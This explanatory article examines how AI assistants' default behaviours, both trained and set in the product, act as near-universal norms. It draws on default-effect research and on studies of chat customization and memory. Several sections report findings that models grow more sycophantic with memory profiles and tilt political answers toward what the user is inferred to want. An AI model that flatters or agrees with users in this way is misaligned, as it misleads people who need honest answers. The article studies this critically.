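# Default settings as de facto universal values in AI systems

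## What a default is in an AI assistant

A default is what a person gets if they make no choice. A new phone has a ringtone before its owner picks one. Someone who does nothing about organ donation is not a donor in countries where donors have to register, but is one in countries where the law presumes consent unless people register a refusal. Experiments and field studies show that more people end up with an option when it is the default, which behavioural scientists call the default effect.

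An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is a chat program that runs on a language model, which a company has trained on very large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Some of the assistant's defaults can be changed on a settings page. Others, such as how long its answers are, how gentle they are and whether it tells people they are wrong, are part of the model itself and have no switch. If most people keep the defaults, most users get the behaviour the company ships, however much the product lets them change.

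### Defaults, hard limits and recommendations

A hard limit is a rule that neither the user nor the operator (a business that builds a product on someone else's model) can change. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec on how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives one example of a hard limit and one of a default. A request for help making a bomb falls under a hard limit, and rewording the request should not change that. By default the model does not abuse people, but it should generally roast a user who asks for it. OpenAI's February 2025 post *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes most of the document as guidelines that users and operators can override.

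A recommendation differs from a default because it has no effect until somebody acts on it. If a settings page says "we suggest turning this off" next to a switch that is on, a person who agrees but closes the page still has the switch on. In practice the distinction is less clear, since people often take a default as a hint about what the company thinks best. OpenAI's description of defaults encourages that reading by calling them the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference.

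### One question about quitting a job

Suppose someone types, "I'm thinking of quitting my job. Should I?" Assistants often get requests for advice. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of a 2025 study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, reports that guidance made up 28.3 percent of ChatGPT conversations, slightly more than writing, at 28.1 percent.

The person has mentioned a job but hasn't said how the model should reply, so defaults determine that. The reply may open with sympathy or go straight to the question of savings. It may run to three sentences or to a page with headings and a list of pros and cons. If the person adds that they have no savings and no other offer but feel wonderful about the idea, the model can encourage them or object. Its readiness to disagree is probably the default that matters most to what happens to the person. If the person is leaving because of a new labour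 law, the model could call the law a bad one or only set out what supporters and opponents think.

Two more defaults do not show in the reply. One controls whether the assistant remembers the chat, and so brings up the job again when the user asks for help with a household budget a month later. The other controls whether the company keeps the chat, including the complaints about the boss, to train later models.

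### Trained defaults and product defaults

A trained default is how training leads a model to behave when no instruction overrides it. Warmth, length, readiness to disagree and political reticence are mainly trained defaults. A product default is set in the application around the model, by the starting position of a switch or menu or by a hidden instruction. Remembering the chat and keeping it for training are product defaults. OpenAI makes the same distinction, noting that the Model Spec covers the model but not product features such as custom instructions and memory.

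A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, hidden from the user, that a developer (the company that trains the model) or an operator gives the model before the user's first message. A careers website could use one to keep every answer under a hundred words. Its visitors would then get short answers by product default, even though the same model would write a page elsewhere, and they couldn't tell from the answer whether its length was a default of the product or of the model. OpenAI has promised never to use system prompts in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

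A company can set different product defaults for different customers. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", agents that carry out errands in the apps a user gives them access to. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reported that dots remember past conversations, learn their owner's preferences, and ask before sensitive steps such as changing a password. Users can add their own rules about what a dot may do and when it needs permission. By December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the company had made dots available on its Plus, Pro and Business plans, while on ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organizations, it had switched them on by default.

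A developer does not fully control trained defaults. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet match the Model Spec in every respect. Training can lag behind the document or teach something that contradicts it, and no training process covers every situation that a very large public will produce. The published rule is a target, so the default that matters to the person with the job question is what the model actually does.

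Trained defaults also differ in how explicit a request must be to change them. Under OpenAI's scheme, tone and style may change in response to an implicit cue, while truthfulness and objectivity should change only when someone explicitly asks. In an example from the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing (OpenAI, 2025). In the job question, a user who writes in short, hurried sentences might reasonably get a short reply, but a user's obvious excitement about quitting should not by itself make the model describe the job market more favorably.

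### What a user can change, and how

Users have several ways to depart from these defaults, though not every product offers all of them.

| Means | What it changes in the job conversation | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A message ("be blunt, three sentences") | Warmth, length, disagreement, political reticence | Usually that chat |
| Custom instructions | The same, by a standing request | Every chat, until the user edits them |
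| Personality menu | Tone, as a ready-made package | Until the user picks another |
| Choice of model | All the trained defaults at once | While the user stays with that model and the company offers it |
| Memory switch | Whether facts from this chat turn up in later ones | Until the user moves it back |
| Privacy switch | Whether the company trains on the user's chats | Until the user moves it back |

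Custom instructions are preferences that a user writes in a settings field, and they apply to every chat. Memory carries facts from earlier chats into later ones, so it can change an answer even if the user never wrote down a preference.

Changing the default takes a little effort. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, a user on the web version opens Settings, selects Personalization, checks that a toggle is on, and types instructions into a field. The field is available on every plan, with a limit of 1,500 characters on Free and Go and 5,000 on Plus and above, and changes apply immediately to all chats. Asking in a message is easier on any one day, but someone who wants blunt answers every morning will spend less effort over a year by filling in the field once.

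OpenAI also uses data on how people use custom instructions to improve its models, and tells users how to opt out. Under this opt-out arrangement, the data is used until a person refuses, whereas an opt-in arrangement would require their agreement first.

### When a customizable product acts like a uniform one

A company can offer many ways to customize its AI assistant, but if few people use them, the assistant will still behave the same way for nearly everyone.

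A setting's uptake, *u*, is the share of users who have changed it from the default. The chance that two randomly chosen users both have the default is (1 − *u*)². In a hypothetical assistant with ten alternative personalities and an uptake of 5 percent, the chance that two users both have the standard personality is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. It would still be about 90 percent if the company offered a hundred alternatives and uptake stayed at 5 percent, but it would drop to 25 percent if uptake were 50 percent. The number of alternatives is not in the formula, so calculating this chance requires measuring uptake.

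The claim holds for only one setting at a time. People who change the tone may not be the people who switch memory off, so the share of users who keep every default can be much smaller than the share who keep any particular one. Uptake also counts people rather than conversations. If the heaviest users are the ones who customize, the share of conversations that depart from the default is larger than the share of users who changed it. Uptake also misses requests made in the chat itself, such as "be blunt", which change the answer without changing a setting.

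The same default can produce different replies. A nurse and a welder who ask about quitting their jobs will get different text, because their work differs and the model adapts to how they write. But both replies follow the same rule. If the model tends to sympathize first and then lay out both sides, it will tend to do that for the nurse, the welder, and everyone else who has not asked for something different.

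That "everyone else" could be a very large group. CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had passed one billion active users, up from 900 million weekly users in late February, and by September the company put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 study explaining that the count is based on logins and browser cookies, so one person with two accounts can be counted twice. No reliable public estimate of distinct people exists, but even with a generous discount for duplicates, the audience for a single company's defaults would be in the hundreds of millions.

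Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, calculates that only about one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pays. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users on ChatGPT's individual plans, led by users of Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. People across this population differ a good deal in how frank they think a stranger should be about someone's career, which is one reason to care whether the assistant is trained to address them all in the same manner.

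*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that about half use chatbots and about a quarter do so daily. ChatGPT reaches 44 percent of adults, up from 34 percent a year earlier. Gemini follows with about a quarter, and Claude and Grok each have about one in ten or fewer. A few companies therefore set the defaults for most American users. One adult in ten turns to chatbots for emotional support, where warmth and readiness to disagree presumably matter more than in a request for a recipe. Only about one adult in five feels extremely or very confident using a chatbot, which is perhaps two in five users, since half of adults do not use one. The survey did not measure whether users could find the settings page.

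### Five views of what follows

One view is that the choice of default matters more than the number of other options users have. Most people never change the default, so the behaviour a developer ships becomes the norm in practice.

An opposing view is that users override defaults by talking to the assistant. They can change its behaviour mid-chat with plain-language instructions, without opening a menu, so a count of changed settings excludes most of the changes they make.

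Others point out that a model has to answer in some manner, so somebody is choosing a default whether they admit it or not. They conclude that developers should choose the default that most benefits users and let users change it.

A fourth group favours active choice where people want different things. In this design, the product preselects nothing and requires the person to choose.

According to the last view, legislators should require protective defaults that users can relax, because companies profit from some defaults, such as keeping chats for training, at their users' expense.

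Some of this disagreement is about facts. Settling it requires knowing how many people change their settings, whether a request typed into a chat works like a setting or stops applying when the chat ends, and whether a model's trained manner is harder to change than an ordinary software setting. It also matters why people keep the default, and a company's statistics don't distinguish those who like it from those who have never noticed it.

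Some questions would remain even with better figures. The person with no savings may want encouragement but be better off with an objection, and the five views differ on who is entitled to decide which one they get. The views also differ on whether leaving a setting unchanged counts as agreeing to it, and on how far a company may set a default for its own benefit.

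## The view that defaults become norms for nearly everyone

The case for this view comes mostly from research outside AI. For about 25 years, behavioural economists have measured what happens when an employer or a government changes a default and leaves every alternative open. Behaviour often shifts a great deal. Supporters of the view argue that if a preselected box can determine whether someone saves for old age, a default can certainly determine something as minor as how many bullet points a chatbot uses.

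### Pensions and organ donors

Much of this research goes back to one large American company, where Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied the effect of automatically enrolling new employees in the 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account. New employees, who previously had to sign up, were now in the plan unless they asked to leave. According to a summary by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, participation among new hires rose by 48 percentage points. Across the whole workforce it was up by only 11 points fifteen months after the change, presumably because most of the staff had already decided under the old rule.

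In an even better-known 2003 study of organ donation, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people in an online experiment to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group read that residents were not donors unless they signed up, and another read that residents were donors unless they declined. A third group had to choose with nothing preselected. Changing the answer took one mouse click. Forty-two percent agreed to be donors under opt-in, compared with 82 percent under opt-out and 79 percent of those who had to choose. The opt-in default apparently kept people from an option that most of them would pick if asked.

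Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. In the four opt-in countries, the share of people who counted as consenting ranged from about 4 percent in Denmark to 27.5 percent in the Netherlands. In the opt-out countries, it was 86 percent in Sweden and at least 98 percent in all the others. The Dutch government had sent more than 12 million letters asking citizens to register, in a country of 15.8 million people, but the consent rate did not change.

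That comparison became a famous chart that people often misread. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, quotes the behavioural economist Dan Ariely describing it as showing the percentage of people willing to donate their organs. But for the opt-out countries, the chart shows the percentage who had not registered an objection, which would include anyone who had never heard of the register.

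Actual donation rates differ much less than consent rates. In most countries the family makes the final decision, whatever the law presumes, and a hospital still needs the staff and equipment to recover an organ. After controlling for transplant infrastructure, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of about 16 percent. That increase matters a lot to the people who receive the organs, but it is far smaller than the difference in consent between Germany (12 percent) and Austria (99.98 percent). *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of presumed-consent policies, treats the default as one factor among many and urges governments to invest in organ procurement as well.

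A default has its full effect on what it directly controls, and less on outcomes that also depend on other people's decisions. Many of an AI assistant's defaults control the outcome directly. If a setting that allows training on chats is on by default and the user leaves it on, the company can train on the chat without anyone else's decision, whereas an organ donation can also depend on relatives and surgeons.

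### How much the effect varies

Famous studies tend to have startling results, so an average over many studies is a better guide. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. For yes-or-no choices, this came to about 27 percentage points. The effect is large for a nudge, which is a change in how options are presented that steers people without removing any options. The paper cites a meta-analysis of healthy-eating nudges that found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations.

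Effects varied widely around that average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default backfired. *I*², the share of the variation between studies that chance differences in sampling cannot explain, was 98 percent. It would be close to zero if every study were measuring the same effect. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a new default will do, in a pension plan or in a chatbot.

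The type of choice explains some of the variation, since defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and, less certainly, smaller ones on environmental choices. But when Jachimowicz and colleagues accounted for this, and for whether a study ran in a laboratory or in the field, online or on paper, *I*² fell only to about 94 percent.

The strength of a default may also depend on how much time people have to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) contrasts the variation in default effects with confident claims in the field, such as a 2013 description of them as "both powerful and law-like". It reports four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample. Preselecting an action made people more likely to take it when they had to decide quickly, but the advantage was trivial or absent when they had more time. If this holds generally, defaults should be strongest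 on a sign-up screen that people tap through in seconds, and weaker for a setting they sit down to think about.

### An experiment on an Afghan payroll

*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) describes an experiment designed to remove the possible causes of people keeping defaults one at a time. It was run with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which paid its staff through their phones. Roshan gave 949 employees a savings account funded by a share of each month's salary. A lottery assigned half of them a starting contribution of 5 percent and the other half a contribution of zero. A second lottery set the company's match at 0, 25 or 50 percent of whatever an employee saved. Anyone could switch to any contribution rate from 0 to 10 percent by contacting human resources in person or by phone, email or text message.

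After two months, 28 percent of the employees who had started at zero were saving, compared with 68 percent of those who had started at 5 percent. The gap was widest among employees who were offered no company match, at 1 percent compared with 48 percent. Starting people at 5 percent raised participation by about as much as a 50 percent match did. Of the employees who were offered that match but started at zero, 39 percent were still saving nothing and so gave up the company's contribution.

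These figures also show that a default can have a very large effect without becoming the norm for nearly everyone. Over the six months of the study, 459 of the 949 employees changed their rate, most of them in the first three weeks. Someone who argues that an AI company's defaults become the norm for nearly all its users therefore needs evidence that few users change them, as well as evidence of a large default effect.

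### Why people keep what they are given

The effort of switching probably explains part of why people keep defaults. Chile once let people decline to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarized statement, which must have put some of them off. But defaults work even where switching is easy. In Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment, people could switch with a single click, and the opt-out default still almost doubled consent. At Roshan, people could switch by text message. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how hard it was to switch in each of their studies, and the ratings did not predict the size of the effect. They caution against reading too much into this, since few of the studies made switching really difficult.

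Another possible explanation, which Craig McKenzie and colleagues examined in 2006, is that people read a default as a recommendation. The Afghan experiment ruled this out by design. Roshan told its employees that a lottery had set their starting rates, and in later surveys none of them mentioned the employer as a reason for keeping the default. Only 6 of 472 employees actively chose the 5 percent rate. Most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10 percent, which would have been unlikely if they had read 5 percent as a recommendation.

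So a 40-point effect can arise without any advice, though advice does seem to strengthen defaults in other cases. Coders in the meta-analysis rated how much each default looked like a recommendation on a scale from 0 to 2, and each extra point was associated with an effect about 0.32 standard deviations larger. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Tannenbaum and colleagues, in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

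Forgetting does not seem to explain why so few employees changed their contribution rate. Blumenstock and colleagues texted some employees their current rate and the number to call to change it, and only 6 of the 224 who got the message changed anything. A phone survey about their finances, which might also have reminded them, led 3 of 441 to make a change. Of the employees whom the company later reached for a financial consultation, 97 percent already knew both their contribution rate and their match.

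Procrastination fits the evidence better. The researchers describe it with a number, β, by which a person discounts everything that lies in the future. If *v* is the eventual reward for switching and *c* is the bother of working out what to switch to, then

- switching now is worth β*v* − *c*
- planning to switch later is worth β*v* − β*c*.

With a reward of 100, a switching effort *c* of 80 and a β of 0.7, switching today is worth 70 − 80 = −10, and switching next week is worth 70 − 56 = 14. The employee therefore plans to switch next week, but faces the same calculation when next week arrives. An employee with a β of 1 gets 20 either way and has no reason to wait. If *c* is zero, the two options are worth the same for everyone, so removing the effort should end the procrastination.

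Blumenstock and colleagues measured β by having employees choose between real payments on different dates. Employees at the 90th percentile of β were 9 percentage points less likely to be at their default than those at the 10th. The relationship was modest, with β alone accounting for about 1 percent of the variation in who stayed at their default.

Lowering *c* produced better evidence. The company phoned a random group of employees and offered to help with the calculations. Of the 469 it set out to call, 54 changed their rate, or 11.5 percent, and 47 of those 54 had asked for help in calculating what they would save at different rates. No other intervention led more than 3 percent to change. Employees seem to have found it harder to decide what to ask for than to send the text message. Even so, nearly nine in ten employees in this group kept their existing rate.

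Loss aversion is the remaining possible explanation. People tend to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size, so if the default is their reference point, what they give up by leaving it weighs more than an equal gain. The most direct test that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite is a 2010 study by Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel, who found that a policy became more attractive when they arbitrarily labelled it the status quo. In the meta-analysis, defaults that the coders thought people would see as the status quo had effects about 0.31 standard deviations larger, though this result was only marginally significant in a stricter check.

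Several of these causes could apply at once to an assistant's tone. Changing it takes about a minute, but a user who finds the answers vaguely irritating must first work out what would be better and describe it, and can always postpone doing so.

### People who have never tried the alternative

Web browsers come with a default search engine, and about nine in ten web searches worldwide go through Google. Google attributes this share to the quality of its search engine, while the US Department of Justice, which sued the company in 2020, attributes it to practices such as paying to be the default. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) designed a field experiment to separate the possible reasons. They recruited American desktop users and recorded their searches through a browser extension, and 1,461 participants completed the study. At the start,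 96 percent of them mostly used Google.

The researchers asked one group of Google users which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2 percent switched to Microsoft's Bing.

Another group could earn $10 by using Bing for two weeks, and then the researchers asked them the same question. About 58 percent switched, and a third of those kept Bing when the payments ended and they had to make an active choice. Of those who kept it, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected.

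A third group got $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no reminder to change back. Two months later, Bing still had a 46 percent share among those who had switched. Asked why they had stayed, 38 percent said they wanted to, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

Allcott and colleagues fit these results to a model in which the share of people who use the search engine that is not their default is

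*s* = (1 − φ) × *S*(*q* − σ(1 − δ)).

Here φ is the fraction of people who never think about the choice, *q* is how much better than the default users believe the rival is (negative if they think it is worse), σ is the one-time effort of switching, and δ is the weight they give the next two weeks relative to the current two. The function *S* converts the expression in brackets into a share of the attentive users, whose tastes differ. Asking people directly to choose removes both φ and σ, which had almost no effect among Google users. Using Bing for two weeks changes *q*, which had a considerable effect. Making Bing the default without asking people to choose reveals φ, because inattentive users stay with Bing even if they prefer Google.

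Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching search engines takes negligible effort and that 34 percent of users are persistently inattentive. Inattention plays a much larger role here than it did at Roshan, perhaps because Roshan sent people monthly text messages about their savings, while search engine users get no such messages.

The results only partly support the view that defaults govern. The model predicts that Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent if all frictions vanished, including users' mistaken beliefs about quality. Google would still have about three quarters of the market because most people prefer it. A high share of users at the default is therefore weak evidence that the default caused their choice. But making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points, at an estimated cost to consumers of $73 per person per year, because many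 people who strongly prefer Google would keep using Bing.

The sample was younger and better educated than American adults overall, and people who take online surveys for money may respond unusually well to a $10 offer. The experiment also left out phones, where switching may be harder. But experience probably matters beyond search. A user who has only had a sympathetic assistant may sincerely say they want a sympathetic one without knowing what a blunt one would be like.

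### Smaller long-run effects and missing studies

In 2024 James Choi, with a partly different team, argued that automatic enrolment adds less to retirement savings in the long run than the early studies had suggested, because employees change jobs, often cash out their accounts when they leave, and frequently opt out of scheduled increases in their contributions. This objection is about wealth more than about choice, so Madrian and Shea's finding on enrolment still stands. As with the organ-donation figures, the default affects the eventual outcome less than it affects what people choose on the form.

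The Afghan evidence is mixed. After the six months, Roshan ended the matching payments and required all employees to choose again. Half of those who had started at 5 percent chose to keep saving, compared with 40 percent of those who had started at zero. So the default had changed what some people wanted, but the gap between the groups had shrunk from 40 percentage points to 10. The survey data also showed no sign that the average employee's total savings had risen, but they were too imprecise to rule out an increase.

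A more serious charge is that the published studies are a biased sample. Journals prefer striking results, so researchers may never publish an experiment in which a nudge has no effect. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled a large number of nudge studies and reported a worthwhile average effect. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data, corrected for publication bias, and found no remaining evidence of an average effect.

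Both teams averaged over many kinds of nudges, including labels, reminders and defaults, so their dispute doesn't settle how well defaults work. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their own collection for missing studies. They estimated that eight were missing and that these had found unusually large effects, so adding them raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. They suggest that researchers may not bother to write up another replication of a well-known result. The estimate is convenient for their case, and they concede that such tests are unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

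Large preregistered experiments offer a firmer answer, because their results do not depend on what other people left unpublished. The Afghan and search-engine experiments were both of this kind, and changing the default had a large effect in both.

### Weak preferences and apparent advice

Jachimowicz and colleagues could only hypothesize that defaults matter most to people without strong preferences, because few of the studies they pooled had measured how strongly people felt. The field experiments fit this hypothesis and suggest that a default has less influence when people have a good enough reason to choose. At Roshan, the effect of the default on participation was 47 percentage points when the company added nothing to savings, 44 points with the 25 percent match and 29 points with the 50 percent match. The effect on how much employees saved fell from 2.4 percent of salary without a match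 to 0.6 percent with the largest match, which was not distinguishable from zero.

Offering Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised Bing's share among them to 31 percent, so many of them must have been close to indifferent between the two. When the offer was $25, about a quarter of searches still went to Google, and the default was probably never the reason those people used it.

Most people seem to have weak preferences about the length and layout of a chat assistant's answers, so the evidence from pensions and search engines should apply best there. It is harder to judge how strongly people feel about an assistant's readiness to disagree. Someone thinking of quitting a job cares very much about the decision but may never have considered how blunt a chatbot should be, and could easily assume that the company has worked out what is best. Keeping chats for training is a different case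 because some users have strong feelings about privacy, and those who distrust the company may take the fact that the setting is on by default as a reason to turn it off.

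## The view that users override defaults by talking

On this view, the evidence from pensions and search engines is a poor guide to chatbots, because it concerns choices that people make rarely and away from the product itself. An employee fills in a pension form once and may not think about it again for ten years, whereas a chatbot user writes a new instruction with every message and can say they dislike an answer and get another within seconds.

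On this view, two of the main explanations for why people keep defaults are also weaker in chat. Many of Roshan's employees seem to have stayed at their starting rate because they found it hard to work out what to ask for. A chat user has a draft to react to, and asking for something "shorter" or "less gushing" takes less thought than describing the ideal answer. Inattention kept about a third of people with whatever search engine they had, but it should matter less when the default is a paragraph the person is already reading. Someone who never opens the settings page may still get blunt, three-sentence answers by asking for them.

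Users can get around the defaults for tone, length and readiness to disagree without changing their settings. They can ask for something else in the chat or switch to another product, and the assistant's memory can also adapt to them without a request. But they can't change whether the company trains on the chat by talking to the assistant.

### What people ask for in real chats

The most recent figures on in-chat requests come from *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic used a model to check 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for eleven behaviours. Users expressed a preference about tone or style in 22.7 percent of the conversations, specified a format in 30 percent, and told Claude how to interact with them in 30 percent. They refined an earlier reply in 85.7 percent.

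The sample favours the argument, though, because it left out small talk and conversations without several exchanges, and Anthropic thinks these users were probably early adopters who are comfortable with AI.

The figures also count conversations rather than people. If every user were equally likely to mention tone in any given chat, then 1 − 0.773¹⁰, or about 92 percent, would mention it at least once in ten chats. If the same users mention it every time and everyone chats equally often, the share is 22.7 percent however many chats they have. The index did not track individual users, so its figures don't establish how many people live with the default.

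In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) followed 7,955 people through 139,535 sessions in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. People kept bringing new kinds of task, roughly two for every three sessions, but they settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests within about five sessions. Users gave the model a role to play in fewer than 10 percent of sessions. Habits from the first sessions tended to last. Core users who had written "act" early on (as in "act as a lawyer") used it in about 17 percent of later sessions, compared with 0.4 percent for the rest. The link between early and later wording remained after Zhu and colleagues allowed for differences between users, although they caution that chat logs can't establish cause.

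This suggests that the same people customize repeatedly while others never start. But the study looked only at the first message of each session, and people often correct an answer after seeing it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also classified the follow-up messages in WildChat. Users retried an earlier request with some feedback in about 27 percent of all their messages, or more than a third of those after the first. Only 1.25 percent expressed praise or satisfaction.

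Jin and colleagues also had a model infer the preferences of 5,000 users from their chat histories. It judged that 36 percent preferred concise answers and 50 percent expansive ones, so any single default length would disappoint many users. They differed much less on tone. Apparently 84.5 percent preferred a serious, professional manner and 4.9 percent a casual, humorous one. These inferences about what users like don't show how many asked for it.

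Requests about values seem to be much rarer than requests about style. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports using a model to search 10,000 opening messages from WildChat for people seeking advice whose own values conflicted, such as security and independence. The model found 23, which was a quarter of the advice-seeking messages (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 35 percent), so only about 90 messages in the whole sample sought advice. OpenAI's figure for guidance is far higher, presumably because it covers a broader category. Even these 23 people had only revealed competing priorities and had not told the chatbot how to weigh them.

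### The same prompt in 800 accounts

An assistant may also give different people different answers even when none of them has asked for anything special. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States and had them paste 13 identical prompts into their own accounts. For comparison, they sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as stateless queries, with no account, memory or earlier conversation for the model to draw on.

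One prompt was "What are some companies I might like? Please list five." Answers to the stateless queries included Tesla 93 percent of the time and the clothing company Patagonia 91 percent. In real accounts the figures were 35 and 37 percent. Answers from real accounts were more varied on all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, by all three measures.

This is good evidence that a model's behaviour in a laboratory can poorly predict what its users see, but weaker evidence that the assistants had adapted to each person. Some of the variety could come from chat history or from location, since one prompt asked for restaurants and another for neighbourhoods in California. It could also come from the hidden instructions that ChatGPT and Gemini add to a conversation. The stateless queries lacked these instructions, which could change the mix of companies for everyone.

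When Wang and colleagues gave the stateless models invented user profiles, the recommendations tended to vary even more than in real accounts. Information about a person is therefore enough to produce this much variety, but the result doesn't establish that profiles caused it in the real accounts.

The accounts were also more personalized than usual. The survey told ChatGPT users to make sure memory was on, and invited them to fill in their custom instructions if they wanted to use them in daily life. Of the 1,606 people who started, half dropped out, many because they did not want to create or log into an account. The researchers checked 32 working links to participants' chats, and four contained earlier conversation, although participants were told to start a fresh chat each time.

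Most importantly, an assistant can vary its recommendations without varying its values. It could suggest different companies to 400 people and flatter all of them equally. Only two of the 13 prompts were about ethics. One asked whether it was acceptable to skip a walk with a friend because "He makes me pick up his dog poop every time." The model could answer only yes or no, which left little room for variety, and the researchers found variety harder to gauge on these prompts.

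### Memory that adapts unasked

ChatGPT saves most memories without an explicit request from the user, although OpenAI's help page on memory has told users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers." *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) finds that only 84 of 2,050 memory entries from real users, or 4 percent, followed an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) puts the share at 4.64 percent of 7,051 memory updates.

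ChatGPT does not always save a view to memory when a user expresses it. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, opened new ChatGPT accounts and gave one liberal opinions and another conservative ones. Stating the opinions up to ten times did not make ChatGPT save them. After a longer discussion it saved the liberal user's support for abortion rights, and then that user's support for diversity programmes at the first mention. After 20 messages it had still not saved the conservative user's opposition to those programmes, and it did so only when the researchers typed "Remember that I oppose DEI programs." With one account on each side, the difference could be due to chance. But a user who had not checked the list of memories would not have known that the command was necessary.

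Memory can also change how an assistant behaves in ways the user never requested. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chats from 38 American students, who sent about 90 messages each. They then compared how five models responded to requests for personal advice with and without a memory profile drawn from those chats. With the profile, excessive agreement rose by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change.

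An assistant with memory might object less to a person's idea of quitting a job in the third month of use than on the first day. This doesn't seem to be an override of the default, because the company decides whether memory starts on, what it stores and how strongly it affects the answers, and a user who changes no settings gets the result.

### How far stated politics moves the answer

The clearest measurements of how much a few words from the user can change a model's answers come from politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. When the prompt gave no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the message began "As a conservative Republican, I want your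 view", the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat raised it less, to between 85 and 93 percent.

The difference may be partly a ceiling effect, since models that already lean left have less room to move further left. But Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When given no information about that person, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. The models may therefore already be adapting their default answers to an imagined user, whom real users replace as soon as they describe themselves.

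Newer models also change their answers depending on the user, though some change them less. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, scored political answers on a five-point scale. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6, with GPT-6 Luna at 0.68. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. Even when the user stated no politics, swapping a phrase such as "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants" reversed the side a model took in 16.9 percent of paired questions for models with public weights, and in 4.2 percent for the closed models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

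A user's stated opinion and political identity seem to affect a model's answers separately. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* and found that some responded more to users' opinions and others more to their stated identity. When users gave both, the answer generally moved by less than the sum of the two effects.

These results support the view that talking changes defaults, but not the view that users choose the change. The conservative Republican asked for the model's view, not for agreement. Deferring to the user is itself a trained default, and it affects people who would have preferred a straight answer.

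### Moving to another assistant

If an assistant won't change how it behaves, a user can switch to one that behaves differently. Assistants do differ, at least on contested political questions. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In the conversations about abortion, the user revealed a position or, for comparison, none, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

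| System | Answers that took no position | Average position across types of user, from 0 (always illegal) to 10 (always legal) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers for most users |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

The positions come only from answers in which the system took one, and most of these systems did so in a minority of conversations. Timoneda also accessed the models directly or ran them on local machines, and the apps the public uses may behave differently.

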